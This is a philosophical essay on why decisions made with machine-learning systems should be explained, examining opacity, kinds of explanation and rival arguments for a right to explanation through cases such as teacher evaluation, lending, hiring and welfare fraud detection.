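# Why Machine-Learning Decisions Should Be Explained: Ethical and Legal Justifications, with Medicine as a Test Case

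## What counts as an explanation of a machine-learning decision

Machine learning is a way of programming computers in which a system derives its settings from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Banks use such systems to assess borrowers, employers to sort job applicants, courts to estimate whether an offender will offend again, and hospitals to make diagnoses. Often nobody can say why a system produced a given output. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have therefore argued that those who rely on these systems should have to explain the resulting decisions, and the field of explainable AI develops techniques for doing so. What they would have to provide depends on what counts as an explanation, and there is little agreement on that. Defining an explanation as the answer to a why-question does not help much because, as Taylor (2023) points out in *Explanation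 and the Right to Explanation*, "an opaque algorithm made the decision" is an answer of a sort but is useless for most purposes.

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. A machine-learning system estimates the risk of lending to her from her income, date of birth and address, and an employee turns her down because of that estimate. When she asks why, she could mean several things. She may want to know which facts about applicants the system uses in general and how it combines them. She may want to know what led to this particular output, such as her income, her address or a mistyped date of birth. She may want to know whether the refusal was right, which an accurate description of the system would not tell her. Or she may only want to know what she would have to change to get the loan next time. A true answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. If she learns that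 a higher income would have changed the result, she knows what to aim for, but not whether the bank was entitled to require that income.

### Written rules, trained models and opacity

How a traditional lending rule works is easy to explain. If a bank refuses everyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income, a clerk can read the rule, apply it to the applicant and find out who wrote it. Most hand-written software is far longer, but *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a development process that starts from stated requirements and proceeds through design and coding to tests of the parts and the whole.

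To build a trained model, by contrast, developers choose a general architecture (such as a neural network, a large web of simple connected units), a learning procedure and a body of past cases, here the records of earlier borrowers and whether they repaid. The procedure then adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its predictions are good enough. Developers do not usually pick these values themselves, and *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) stresses that they therefore do not wholly determine how the system solves its problem. A parameter has its value because that value helped the predictions during training, whether or not anyone thought it a good reason for refusing a loan.

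The developers can normally look up the parameters but have difficulty interpreting them, because the effect of one parameter depends on the values of many others, and the model may combine its inputs into categories that have no name. Zednik imagines a loan system whose internal categories roughly match character traits such as "honest" or "foolhardy". An applicant who once fell for a Ponzi scheme looks unremarkable to the bank's staff. The system, through some nonlinear combination of data points, classes the applicant as foolhardy and returns a high risk, but a printout of the parameters would not show that it had done so.

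Complexity of this sort is one source of *opacity*, the condition of a system whose outputs people cannot trace to reasons they understand. Another is secrecy. If a lender guards its model as a trade secret, even a simple scoring formula is opaque to customers. A third is lack of expertise, since an applicant who cannot read code may not understand the model even if the bank publishes everything. Disclosure removes secrecy, and a clear explainer can make up for missing expertise, but neither helps much with complexity, which makes the system hard to understand even for its developers. Opacity is therefore always relative to a person. Zednik adopts a definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements that matter for explaining it.

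### Causes, purposes and reasons

The applicant's question about what produced the output calls for a *causal* explanation. On a widely held view, which Taylor adopts, we explain an event at least partly by finding what made a difference to it. For example, a thrown rock helps explain a broken window because the window would not have broken if nobody had thrown it. Likewise, if the system would have returned a low risk for an otherwise identical applicant with a higher income, then income belongs in the explanation of its output. Some factors that made a difference aren't worth citing, such as the electricity without which there would have been no refusal. Which factors to mention depends on the context. In Taylor's example of a stolen car, an engineer may want to know about the forces on the glass, while a friend of the thief wants to know why he did it.

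The friend wants an *intentional* explanation, one that accounts for behaviour by beliefs, desires and purposes. If a human loan officer had made the decision, we could easily say that she believed the applicant would not repay and wanted to protect the bank. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) cites evidence that people can view machines this way too, and suggests that explanations in terms of purpose may be particularly effective when they do. But an explanation can be easy to grasp without being true. Saying that the system wanted to avoid a default may sound natural, but it is safer to attribute that purpose to the bank, which chose what the model should predict.

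A *normative* explanation addresses whether the refusal was right. According to *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), such explanations account for why something has the normative features it has, for instance why an action is wrong or unfair. They can criticise the bank's decision or defend it. "The refusal was unfair because it depended on where she was born" and "the refusal was justified because she could not have afforded the repayments" are both normative explanations. McDermid and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for explanations that offer good reasons for a decision and so can justify it to the people affected. They hold that the technical methods of explainable AI do not supply these. The methods can show that a certain feature carried a large weight in the model, but only the people who built and trained the model can be asked to defend giving it that weight.

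Philosophers of action draw a related distinction between two kinds of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* roughly defines *normative reasons* as those that favour or justify an action, as a well-informed and impartial observer would judge, and *motivating reasons* as those that the person acting takes to favour the action and that guide her in doing it. A decision can have one without the other. Suppose a loan officer turns the applicant down because she was born abroad, when her debts are so large that she could never have repaid. Her birthplace was the motivating reason, and her debts are a normative reason that played no part. The outcome is defensible, but she has a serious complaint about how the officer reached it. In a second case, a conscientious officer refuses her because of a default that belongs to another customer of the same name. His motive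 is blameless, but nothing in her actual circumstances justifies the refusal.

*Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a book on the philosophical foundations of explainable AI, leaves open whether explanations of AI should be modelled on theories of human motivating reasons or need a theory of their own. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that professional users need explanations that give reasons. In their example, a personnel manager named Herbert must decide on the application of April, a Black woman whom a hiring system may have ranked last because of her race and gender. Herbert needs some explanation of the system's recommendation to be properly responsible for following or overruling it. Reasons are especially suitable because he can compare them with his own when he and the system disagree. Brand and Nannini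 (2023) make a similar argument in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* about a bank employee, who can ask whether the system's motivating reasons are also good ones and endorse or reject its output accordingly.

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, replies that this picture is mistaken. Someone who acts for a reason takes it to count in favour of the action, and it is unclear how a black-box model's internal states could amount to such an attitude. A model also lacks recognisable concerns and beliefs that would make its output look sensible. The techniques are better understood as giving causal explanations, and talk of reasons may lead users to expect too much and rely on the system too heavily.

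Graff seems to be right about the wording. Applied to a model, "motivating reason" is at best shorthand for whatever input or pattern led to the output. But the explanation is still useful to the bank employee. If she learns that the address raised the risk score, she has learned a cause, and she can ask for herself whether an address is a good reason to refuse a loan. She should not assume that anyone has already considered that question.

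### Three kinds of transparency

*Transparency*, or openness about how a model reaches its outputs, takes several forms, as explanation does. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets aside secrecy and lack of expertise and asks what even skilled users of a complex system may not know. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm, and *run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with the actual hardware and data. In the loan case, an analyst could know in outline how the system gets from income and address to a risk score without knowing how the code does it. The analyst could know both and still not know that, for this run, a clerk entered the applicant's date of birth day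 first when the system expected year first.

Creel holds that one can have any of these without the others, so a bank could publish its code without answering its applicant. The scientific cases support this. Researchers on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, computed the same function with two standard software packages and, by comparing the results, found coding errors that their field had not known about. They had known what the code was supposed to calculate, but not how it did so. In telescopes carried by balloons, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics, a fault that studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal. The risk scores that American courts consult in bail and sentencing decisions are closer to the loan case. These scores often draw on records of past arrests, and if police arrest members of one racial group more often for the same conduct, the scores inherit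 the skew. To discover this, one has to know how the data were produced. In a small enough neural network, one can trace every unit's response to a given input and still not know what rule the whole network has learned.

Engineers can respond, broadly, by building an *interpretable model*, one simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, or by keeping the opaque model and adding a *post hoc explanation*, an account of its output that a second method (LIME and SHAP are the best known) produces afterwards. A *counterfactual explanation* states which change in the input would have changed the decision, so it can help an applicant who wants to know what to do differently. Any post hoc explanation can be questioned on its *faithfulness*, or how accurately it describes what the model did. Explanations also vary in scope. McDermid and colleagues call an explanation local if it concerns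 a single output and global if it concerns the model as a whole. A local explanation may be all the applicant needs to plan, but Taylor observes that to judge whether the bank treats people equally, one must know how it applies its criteria across the population.

### Who is asking

Zednik's framework is the most developed attempt to match explanations to the people who ask for them. It takes its list of roles from an earlier taxonomy by Tomsett and colleagues, and its questions from David Marr, whose work on vision distinguished several levels at which one can analyse an information-processing system. The bank teller who types in the application needs to know *what* the system does: which inputs it requires, in which format, and which output to pass on. The employee who makes the decision needs to understand that an output of 0.794 stands for a fairly high risk. The *decision subject*, the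 person the bank is deciding about, wants to know which facts about her contributed to the result, and a regulator wants to know whether the model associates a foreign birthplace with high risk. Zednik classes the questions of the employee, the decision subject and the regulator as *why* questions. Developers, who have to repair and improve the system, must also ask *how* it gets from input to output, through which intermediate steps and categories, and sometimes *where* in the hardware this happens.

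A what-question is about the function *f* that maps the system's input states to its output states, while a why-question, in the special sense used here, is about a regularity *f′* in the world between the things those states represent. To answer a why-question, one shows that *f* corresponds to *f′*. Zednik illustrates this with a story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. It sorted the photographs correctly, but only because the friendly tanks had all been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud. To discover this, one has to examine the environment in which the system learned as well as its internal workings.

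The framework shows why a list of parameters would be useless to nearly everyone in the bank, but its why-questions are not yet normative. Suppose borrowers born abroad did default more often in the bank's records. The model would be tracking a genuine regularity and the why-question would have a complete answer, but the regulator would still have to decide whether the bank may use birthplace in this way. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, makes a similar objection: the framework covers what people need to know but neglects social and ethical values, and its roles leave out ethicists, policy-makers and social scientists. Kasirzadeh traces the rejection of a job applicant, Nora, through the training data, the learning process, the learned function, the representation of Nora as a set of measured features, and the output. One can ask why at each stage, but most technical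 methods address only the learned function or the features that mattered in her case, so they do not explain the choice of data or of what to measure about a person.

The list of roles also omits the general public, although people who have never applied for a loan may well care how lenders decide who gets credit. And Zednik moves rather quickly from what people need to know to what they are entitled to know. He finds it reasonable that European data protection law should give decision subjects answers to why-questions but not to how-questions, because their personal data belong to them while the data structures belong to the company. Ownership may explain why the company would prefer to keep its workings private, but it hardly settles whether the company may withhold them from an applicant who suspects that an error in them led to her rejection.

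Even if an explanation would help someone, it does not follow that anyone owes it to her. Taylor notes that a right to explanation needs grounds strong enough to justify the burden of providing one. There are four main positions on whether such grounds exist. The first is that people need explanations of decisions about them in order to act for themselves, by planning around the rules, pressing their interests and challenging mistakes. The second is that the public must be able to judge whether those who exercise power through machine-learning systems do so legitimately. The third, which Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) defend in *Justifiability and AI*, is that people need a justification of the decision in normative reasons rather than an account of the model. The fourth is that tested reliability can be enough, much as doctors and patients trust paracetamol although nobody fully understands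 how it works.

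## The claim of the person affected: explanation as a means of acting for oneself

In 2009, Washington, D.C., set out to improve its schools. It adopted IMPACT, a complex, proprietary model from Mathematica Policy Research for evaluating teachers, and used the results in deciding whom to fire. Teachers could find nobody to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher who had seen colleagues fired, asked how anyone could justify judging people by "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation". In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people in this position have a moral right to an explanation, because without one they cannot act effectively on their own behalf.

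Vredenburgh illustrates the problem with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which police arrest Josef K. for an offence that nobody will name. He never learns the rules of the procedure either, and within a year officials kill him. The outcome seems arbitrary, because K. could not have adjusted his conduct to rules he did not know, and also inevitable, because he cannot show that he is innocent. Vredenburgh intends her argument to cover any bureaucracy that keeps people uninformed in this way, whether or not it uses computers.

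### From a complaint to a right

To argue that explanation is a right and not just a good thing to have, Vredenburgh uses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of rights. On this account, a right limits the discretion of individuals or institutions because unlimited discretion would have unacceptable results. Such limits burden those who must respect them and can have bad effects on others, so a proposed right has to meet three conditions. It must protect a morally weighty and widespread interest that is under threat. It must be necessary, meaning that it protects the interest better than the alternatives would. Its burdens and other bad effects must also be tolerable, which for Scanlon means that nobody could reasonably reject the arrangement.

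In practice, this means comparing what people could reasonably object to without the right, and what would meet their objections, with what others could object to once the right was in force. In the Washington case, the fired teachers have a complaint if there is no such right. With the right in force, the city could object to having to document its reasons, and some pupils might also object if a method the city could explain turned out to be worse at identifying bad teaching.

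The right to an explanation would be a claim right, meaning that decision-makers would have a duty to explain. If people were merely free to ask, they would have to rely on the goodwill of the institution they were complaining about to learn anything.

### Acting for oneself inside an institution

Vredenburgh wants to protect people's interest in *informed self-advocacy*, a cluster of abilities to represent one's interests to decision-makers and to pursue them under an institution's rules. She divides it into representation, agency and accountability. Representation is the ability to influence what the rules are. Citizens should have an equal opportunity to influence public decisions. A private firm's customers and employees generally have no claim to an equal say, but the firm should still consider their interests, and people are often the best judges of their own interests. Agency is the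 ability to plan for future decisions. Someone who wants a particular post may need years to acquire the right qualifications, and she cannot sensibly begin until she knows which ones count. Accountability is the ability to seek correction of the institution's past mistakes and unfair decisions. Agency depends on accountability, because there is little point in spending years on a requirement if a clerical error can undo the effort and nobody will correct it.

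Many people make choices that affect us without owing us an explanation, as when a neighbour decides whom to invite to dinner. Vredenburgh limits the claim to an explanation to institutions that are hierarchical and that people cannot avoid. In a hierarchy, those at the top set standards, impose sanctions and distribute benefits, and they may do so for bad reasons. The people under the rules often do not know them, and the people who write the rules know little about those they affect. Hierarchies can still be very productive, and Vredenburgh does not think that every difference in power warrants expensive safeguards. They are warranted when people cannot realistically stay out, either because the institution has coercive power or because it distributes goods that matter for justice. Nobody forces a woman to apply for a loan, for example, but where people need credit to carry out reasonable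 plans, they have little choice but to deal with banks.

On this view, such institutions are legitimate and fair only if the people under them can act for themselves. Most of us accept that the state may punish someone only if she had a chance to obey the law, and she had no such chance if she could not find out what the law was. Similarly, competition for scarce jobs is fair only if candidates are roughly equally able to meet the criteria. Opaque systems threaten both conditions. For example, some online platforms automatically remove workers whose ratings fall below a certain level.

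It is less clear which institutions count as unavoidable. An applicant can easily avoid one employer, but can hardly avoid a labour market in which most employers use similar screening software. Vredenburgh stays neutral on exactly what fairness and legitimacy require in economic life, so her argument applies more securely to courts and welfare offices than to any given firm.

### The rules and the reasons for them

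Vredenburgh derives the content of the right from what each of these abilities requires. For representation and accountability, people need *rule-based normative explanations*, which state the relevant rule and the main reasons for having it or for applying it as the institution did. In late 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator, sought public comments on repealing net neutrality, the requirement that internet providers treat all traffic equally. If it had only asked whether providers should have to treat all traffic equally, many people would not have understood the question or known which considerations mattered. American agencies therefore issue a notice that sets out the need for a proposed rule and the reasons for it, and people can then consider how those reasons bear on their interests. Such an explanation is less demanding than a full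 public justification, which would have to offer reasons that all citizens should find reasonable.

To exercise agency, people need *rule-based causal explanations*, which combine the rules behind a decision with generalisations about what causes what in a population. A bank would state what it looks for in borrowers and what tends to make people repay. It would not have to reconstruct how its system arrived at one applicant's score, whereas counterfactual explanations concern the model's own inputs and outputs. Vredenburgh also argues that people would have less reason to game the system. If a ranking of universities treats recreational facilities as a proxy for student welfare, a university can climb the ranking by building a gym that does its students little good. If the university is told what actually improves welfare, it can work on that instead.

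However, the factors that cause people to repay can differ from those the bank's system uses to predict repayment. Suppose the system gives weight to a postcode that correlates with repayment but has no effect on it. An applicant who follows the causal explanation and pays off her debts becomes a better borrower, but the bank may still turn her down because of her postcode. The explanation helps her only if the stated rules mention the postcode. Its usefulness therefore depends largely on whether the bank states the rules its system in effect follows.

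One could also object that people who want to challenge a decision need only evidence that something has gone wrong. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer rejected him. All the applications involved personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier, but had received no negative feedback on his behaviour at work since then. Nobody had explained the rejections, but the test result was enough evidence for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a discrimination complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

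Vredenburgh replies that most applicants do not have a lawyer for a father. Laypeople often cannot tell that using a feature is objectionable, even when they know it was used. Some employers, for example, treat applicants' credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness, though it is doubtful that they are a good one. A woman who learns that she lost a job because of her credit score probably does not know that the employer took it as a sign of trustworthiness, let alone that it is a poor one. She would need to know the employer's reasons to challenge them.

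The reply shows that most people need more than bare evidence, but it does not show that an explanation would be enough. Behm had access to legal expertise, so he managed without an explanation. Vredenburgh does not claim that his case establishes a duty to explain most hiring decisions, since the protections against discrimination may be morally unusual. But she does include expertise in the right to explanation itself, to answer what she considers the most serious objection to that right.

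### Too simple to use or too costly to give

An explanation helps only if it is true and the person can understand it. Someone who relies on a false one will change her behaviour for nothing or contest the wrong point. But if the system is complicated, a true account may be usable only by experts and those who can pay them, while a simple account may leave out what matters. The bank could avoid this problem by telling each applicant exactly what she needs to know, but it would then have to collect extensive data about her, document every decision in detail and pay people to deliver the results. Explanations therefore seem to be either too abstract to help the applicant or too expensive for the bank.

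Vredenburgh answers that decision-makers owe only high-level descriptions of their rules, together with free access to experts who can help people use them. Such descriptions provide what Creel calls functional transparency. Experts can usually read the rules of a simple model, such as a decision tree, from the model itself. For a neural network, engineers can build a simpler model with explicit rules and test whether the two give the same outputs for new inputs. The bank can keep using the complex model to make decisions and use the simpler one to explain them. Similarly, officials in organisations fill the gaps in written rules with their own rules of thumb, but the written rules still roughly explain what they do. Vredenburgh cites British guidance on workplace discipline as evidence that employers can bear the burden, since it already requires clear rules and a record of the reasons for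 any action.

A general rule can help someone who thinks the institution has made a mistake in her own case. Vredenburgh's example is a system the Australian government used to look for welfare fraud. It spread a person's yearly income evenly across the fortnights of the year and issued a debt notice if the result was too high for the benefits she had received. Suppose a fruit picker earns $26,000 in thirteen fortnights and claims benefits in the other thirteen, when she earns nothing. The system would assign her $1,000 for every fortnight, and the government could demand repayment of money she had been entitled to. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people were able to correct such mistakes without detailed information about how the system had handled their own files.

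This example supports her argument, but it is an easy one because averaging can be stated in one sentence and anyone with irregular work can see what is wrong with it. A large trained model may have no such rule for campaigners to publicise. Any simpler model used to explain it will misdescribe some cases, and these may well include people whom the large model misjudged for unusual reasons.

Vredenburgh's second defence is that institutions need not explain every decision before any suspicion arises. American discrimination law relies on statistical patterns because the motives behind a single rejection are hard to establish. Under one rule of thumb, a hiring procedure is suspect if it selects members of a protected group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. If an employer hired 50% of the men who applied and 30% of the women, the women's rate would be 60% of the men's,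 and the employer would have to justify the procedure.

The free experts are there to help people use all this. When Indiana ran a pilot programme to automate decisions about welfare eligibility, people received notices refusing them benefits for "failure to cooperate". Before the pilot, as a state senator pointed out, they could have called their caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing, but now they had nobody to call. Caseworkers explain the rules and help people obtain what they are entitled to. An adviser who sees many applicants can also notice patterns, such as people with the same diagnosis repeatedly failing the same test. Vredenburgh adds that people have other things to do than study every institution that affects them.

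Experience with privacy law suggests that Vredenburgh's argument depends heavily on these free experts. Edwards and Veale (2018) observe in *Enslaving the Algorithm* that individual privacy rights have placed an unreasonable burden on the average person, and they warn of a "transparency fallacy", an illusion of remedy that brings no substantive help. They think the danger is greater because meaningful information about algorithms is easier to provide than people commonly think. They would keep individual rights but give more attention to other measures, including agencies that act for users to control how companies design their systems. Such an agency would resemble Vredenburgh's experts, except that it could intervene before anyone had a grievance. Vredenburgh argues that experts are affordable because most of what they need to know concerns the institution and not the individual. Her claim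 is plausible but not established, since she doesn't estimate the cost.

Some systems may permit only very abstract and somewhat inaccurate descriptions, which can give people a false sense that they understand. For Vredenburgh, how much of this to accept depends on the stakes. The right does not apply when the stakes are low. When they are high, an institution that imposes harms or distributes entitlements may not use a procedure so opaque that people have no opportunity to learn how to comply. An institution that distributes benefits, such as jobs, has more latitude, and the free expert might even be an AI system. What people are owed also depends on the surrounding society. If poorer people need loans to get an education, a mistaken refusal does more damage, so banks owe applicants more detail. The details of any one scoring model matter less if banks have to use several different ones.

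Vredenburgh allows the extra latitude for benefits because equality of opportunity requires only that candidates be equally well placed relative to one another. But if a hiring system is so opaque that no candidate has any idea what it rewards, all of them are equally well placed. She could answer that in practice some people will have inside knowledge, or that rejected candidates still need to be able to detect mistakes. Even so, the candidates seem to have a complaint that does not depend on how their rivals fare.

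### A reliable system that nobody can plan around

In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) illustrates that complaint with an imaginary system called GOV-1, which uses a questionnaire to select people for all government jobs. No team of humans or rival algorithm would choose better candidates. Applicants can have another system reconsider them, the government takes responsibility for any errors, and the public trusts the system. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers. A student who wants a government career cannot tell whether to work for high grades or to get into an exchange programme, or whether it was a mistake to give up her role in the student union for an extra mathematics credit. She also cannot properly weigh this ambition against raising a family or learning the sitar.

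Vaassen concludes that opacity can undermine autonomy, the ability to shape one's life according to one's own goals, even when a system is reliable and fair. Vaassen defines opacity causally. A system is opaque to someone to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp what makes a difference to its outcomes, so a person facing an opaque system does not know how to influence it. Vaassen argues that this ignorance matters morally when the decision can change her life. It also reduces her responsibility for the result, because her intentions have less bearing on what happens.

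The student needs to know what changes GOV-1's output, and Vredenburgh's causal explanations might not give her that information. A sound account of what makes people good civil servants would not help her much if GOV-1 selected them by other signs. She does not need every detail, however. Hardly anybody would need to be told that leaving numerals out of one's Twitter handle raised the chances of white women with foreign law degrees by 0.02 percent and made no difference to anyone else, but every prospective applicant should know if people without a university degree almost never got in. Vaassen thinks that investigators may be able to find such robust patterns by comparing inputs with outputs, without examining the system's internal workings, but treats the reliability of current methods for doing this as an open empirical question.

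This argument supports something weaker than a right, because Vaassen defends transparency as a means to autonomy and accepts that other goods can outweigh it. If attending an expensive private university improves an applicant's chances, publishing that fact may mainly help those who can afford one. If students learn that GOV-1 rewards debating, they may join debate clubs to improve their applications, and membership will then be a less reliable sign of the relevant skills. Some explanations also give people no control at all. A man who learns that a system marks him down for his birthplace cannot change it and can use the information only to object. That use fits Vredenburgh's notion of accountability better than it fits planning.

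### Consent to what nobody can foresee

A company that uses people's data usually asks for their consent first. Kim and Routledge (2022), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, derive a right to explanation from that request. They analyse informed consent as a relation with four parts: a person, a company, what the company does to the person, and the explanation under which the person consents to it. When someone accepts an online service's terms, for example, she consents to the processing of her data under the explanation she gets in advance. Traditional consent thus already includes a right to some explanation beforehand.

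With machine learning, however, the advance explanation cannot be complete. The company cannot say exactly which data its system will use or what it will infer from them, since the system is meant to find patterns that nobody specified. Kim and Routledge therefore treat consent as an invitation to trust, which binds the company much as a promise would. Trusting a party means accepting a risk in the belief that it is competent and committed. In a commercial relationship the commitment need not involve goodwill, but the company must be ready to answer for what it does. Its willingness to explain afterwards is evidence of this readiness, and without such evidence the user's consent is not properly informed.

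Kim and Routledge distinguish two rights to an explanation after the fact. People whom the company has harmed or wronged have a right to a *remedial* explanation. When Apple launched its credit card in August 2019, David and Jamie Hansson both applied. His credit limit was twenty times hers, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. A customer service representative blamed the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs, Apple's partner, stated that it did not base decisions on gender. Kim and Routledge argue that raising her limit would not have been an adequate remedy, because one has to know what happened to identify who should correct what, and because a genuine apology includes an explanation. People who have suffered no harm have a right to an *updating* explanation of how the company has been using their data. Kim and Routledge compare them to a patient who consented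 to the removal of tissue and should have a veto if researchers later want to use it. Trust ought to change with the evidence, so users need new evidence to decide whether to keep trusting the company.

To show what a company could provide, Kim and Routledge use a simple model whose score is a weighted sum, *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *βₖxₖ*. Each *x* is a characteristic of the applicant, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and each *β* is the weight that the model learned for it. A generic explanation lists the characteristics with the largest weights. A specific one lists those with the largest products *βx* for this applicant. Suppose income has a weight of 0.8, and how long someone has had a credit card has a weight of 0.3. If an applicant's income is 0.2 below average on this scale and her credit history is 3 below, income lowers her score by 0.16 and credit history lowers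 it by 0.9. The generic explanation would list income first, but the specific one would start with her short credit history. Specific explanations go further than Vredenburgh, who does not usually require an account of the individual output.

The argument also applies to people about whom nobody has made a decision. Someone who picks out traffic lights in an online test to prove she is human may be producing training data for military drones, and Kim and Routledge think she is entitled to an update. But they concede that the right has much less basis where an institution may act without consent. The police did not need Josef K.'s consent to arrest him, and a tax office does not need ours. The argument from consent is therefore weakest for people facing the coercive institutions that Vredenburgh is most concerned with.

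Another weakness is the premise that only readiness to explain provides assurance. Kim and Routledge later call this readiness a fitting sign of commitment, but perhaps not the only one. If regular independent audits and guaranteed compensation could also make trust reasonable, consent would not strictly require explanations. They respond to the suggestion of compensation by saying that people first need to be able to check whether they have been wronged. That is a good answer, but an auditor might do the checking for them.

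### When the criteria are still to be discovered

Vredenburgh's condition that the burdens of explaining be tolerable is also open to challenge, since explaining may make the decisions themselves worse. Cordasco and Véliz (2026, *Journal of Business Ethics*) argue that explanations serve self-advocacy only if they are reliable (they track the truth) and verifiable (others can check them independently). Both requirements conflict with accuracy in "open-ended decision environments", where decision-makers have to discover the criteria instead of stipulating them in advance. The conflict arises for human decision-makers and has a structural analogue in AI systems. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to explanation, because a duty to give thick explanations would systematically lower the quality of decisions.

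A panel choosing a head for a failing school may realise only during the interviews that the school needs someone who can win back the parents. Its members may recognise this ability in a candidate without being able to prove that she has it. If they must give reasons that an outsider can check, they will be tempted to rely on years of experience and examination results instead. Vaassen reports a related argument by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, that experts who must make their reasons accessible to laypeople may restrict themselves to reasons that laypeople can appreciate. A welfare office is in a different position, because the legislature has already set the criteria for who qualifies.

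Vredenburgh can reply that the right she defends does not require institutions to decide by simple rules. They may decide with a complex model and explain with a simpler one, so the decisions need not get worse. But the explanation is then an approximation, and the less closely it matches the complex model, the less reliable it is in Cordasco and Véliz's sense. It would have to be accurate enough for people to plan and complain, which may be possible for some systems and not for others.

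A better reply is that Vredenburgh's demands vary with the type of decision. They are strictest for harms and entitlements, where the criteria are often set in advance, and looser for benefits such as jobs, where the criteria are more often open-ended. Cordasco and Véliz accept that institutions sometimes owe thick explanations, on grounds of legality, fairness and trust. Vredenburgh thinks self-advocacy matters largely because institutions cannot be fair and legitimate without it, so the two sides would probably agree about many actual cases.

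They would still disagree about IMPACT. We plausibly have to discover what makes someone a good teacher, yet losing one's job is a serious harm. If Vredenburgh counts dismissal as a harm under her own test, she has to rule out a model whose standards teachers have no opportunity to understand, even if it identifies bad teachers more accurately than any alternative. Ruling it out would make pupils worse off, and she has to show that they could not reasonably object. She could say that a teacher has a stronger complaint about losing her livelihood under unknown standards than each pupil has about a modest loss in the quality of selection. That seems right if the loss is modest, but not if the explainable method leaves many more children with incompetent teachers.

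An institution may sometimes avoid the choice by using the system differently. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, holds that the ability to explain decisions is what matters, and that people supported by opaque systems can still explain their decisions as long as they are not reduced to checking outputs. Washington, for instance, could have used its scores to choose which classrooms to visit and then fired teachers only for what the visitors saw. The model would still influence which teachers were scrutinized, but a dismissed teacher could learn the reasons and dispute them.

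### Whether other remedies would do as well

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, question the condition of necessity. They distinguish several meanings of a right to an explanation, including an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision and a higher-level explanation of a whole system of automated decision-making. They argue that people either do not need such a right, cannot have it, or could get what its defenders want more effectively by other means. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to expose an unjustified decision, but consider these cases too rare and scattered to support anything as weighty as a right. Taylor reaches a similar position from the philosophy of explanation, arguing that satisfying the motives for wanting explanations requires something that is difficult if not impossible to extract from automated systems, and that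 we should judge the systems by their outcomes.

The Australian debt notices give this view some support. Explaining the averaging method helped people contest their notices one by one, but the government would have helped all of them at once by abandoning the method. Likewise, an auditor with access to thousands of applications is far better placed than any applicant to find out whether a personality test screens out people with bipolar disorder.

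Vredenburgh's condition requires only that an explanation protect the interest better than the alternatives, so she does not have to show that it is ever the only remedy. The cases that Karlan and Kugelberg concede are rare, but that does not settle the question. Few people ever need a criminal defence lawyer, and we do not usually think this counts against a right to one. Nobody can pick out the unjustified decisions beforehand, and, as Vredenburgh notes, an appeals process does not help people who cannot tell whether they should appeal. Her opponents could answer that a second reviewer might look at every refusal, whether or not anyone complained. For errors in individual files, such as a mistyped date of birth, this might work as well as an explanation if the institution paid for a careful review and the reviewer did not copy the error.

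Karlan and Kugelberg also object that defenders of a right to explanation demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for comparable matters in social and scientific policy. This objection does not apply straightforwardly to Vredenburgh, who bases the right on people's position in hierarchies they cannot leave and extends it to human bureaucracies.

Audits and reviews substitute least well for explanation when people need to plan. Even if they ensure that GOV-1 makes no mistakes, the student still does not know which courses to take. She needs advance notice of the criteria, which the government could publish for everyone without explaining any particular decision. The teacher who has already lost her job has a stronger case for an individual explanation. She wants to know whether the city had good grounds for dismissing her, and she cannot learn that from statistics showing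 that the model is usually right.

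## The claim of the public: explanation as a condition of legitimate power

Washington's residents also had a stake in how the city evaluated its teachers. The city fired teachers on their behalf, and they did not know how the scores worked either. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that those who use such systems owe explanations primarily to the political community, and not only to the people they decide about. Lazar presents this as a complement to Vredenburgh's argument about what people need in order to act for themselves, and asks what citizens need in order to judge whether the right people are exercising power over them in the right way.

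### The right people, in the right way

For Lazar, someone has power over others if she can shape their prospects, options, beliefs or desires and they cannot do the same to her. Computational systems allow fewer people to have more of this power. For example, COMPAS, one of the risk scores that American courts consult in bail decisions, is a trade secret of the company Northpointe. Previously, people could influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. The head of Northpointe can do so by telling the engineers to use a different definition of fairness. Even if the change makes only a small difference to each defendant, being able to affect so many of them is a good deal of power.

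Power can serve good ends, such as protecting the weak, but on Lazar's view good ends are not enough to justify it, even when it is held by a wise and benign dictator. The powerful must also have *procedural legitimacy*, which means staying within set limits, following rules that people can know in advance, treating like cases alike, letting people answer the evidence against them, and being open to challenge and removal. They must also have *proper authority*, which Lazar thinks comes from being authorised by the people subject to their power, usually through democratic processes. Officials who have power over us in a particular decision are then subject to our power, because we appoint them and set their rules. Only an exceptionally important goal can excuse a failure to meet these standards.

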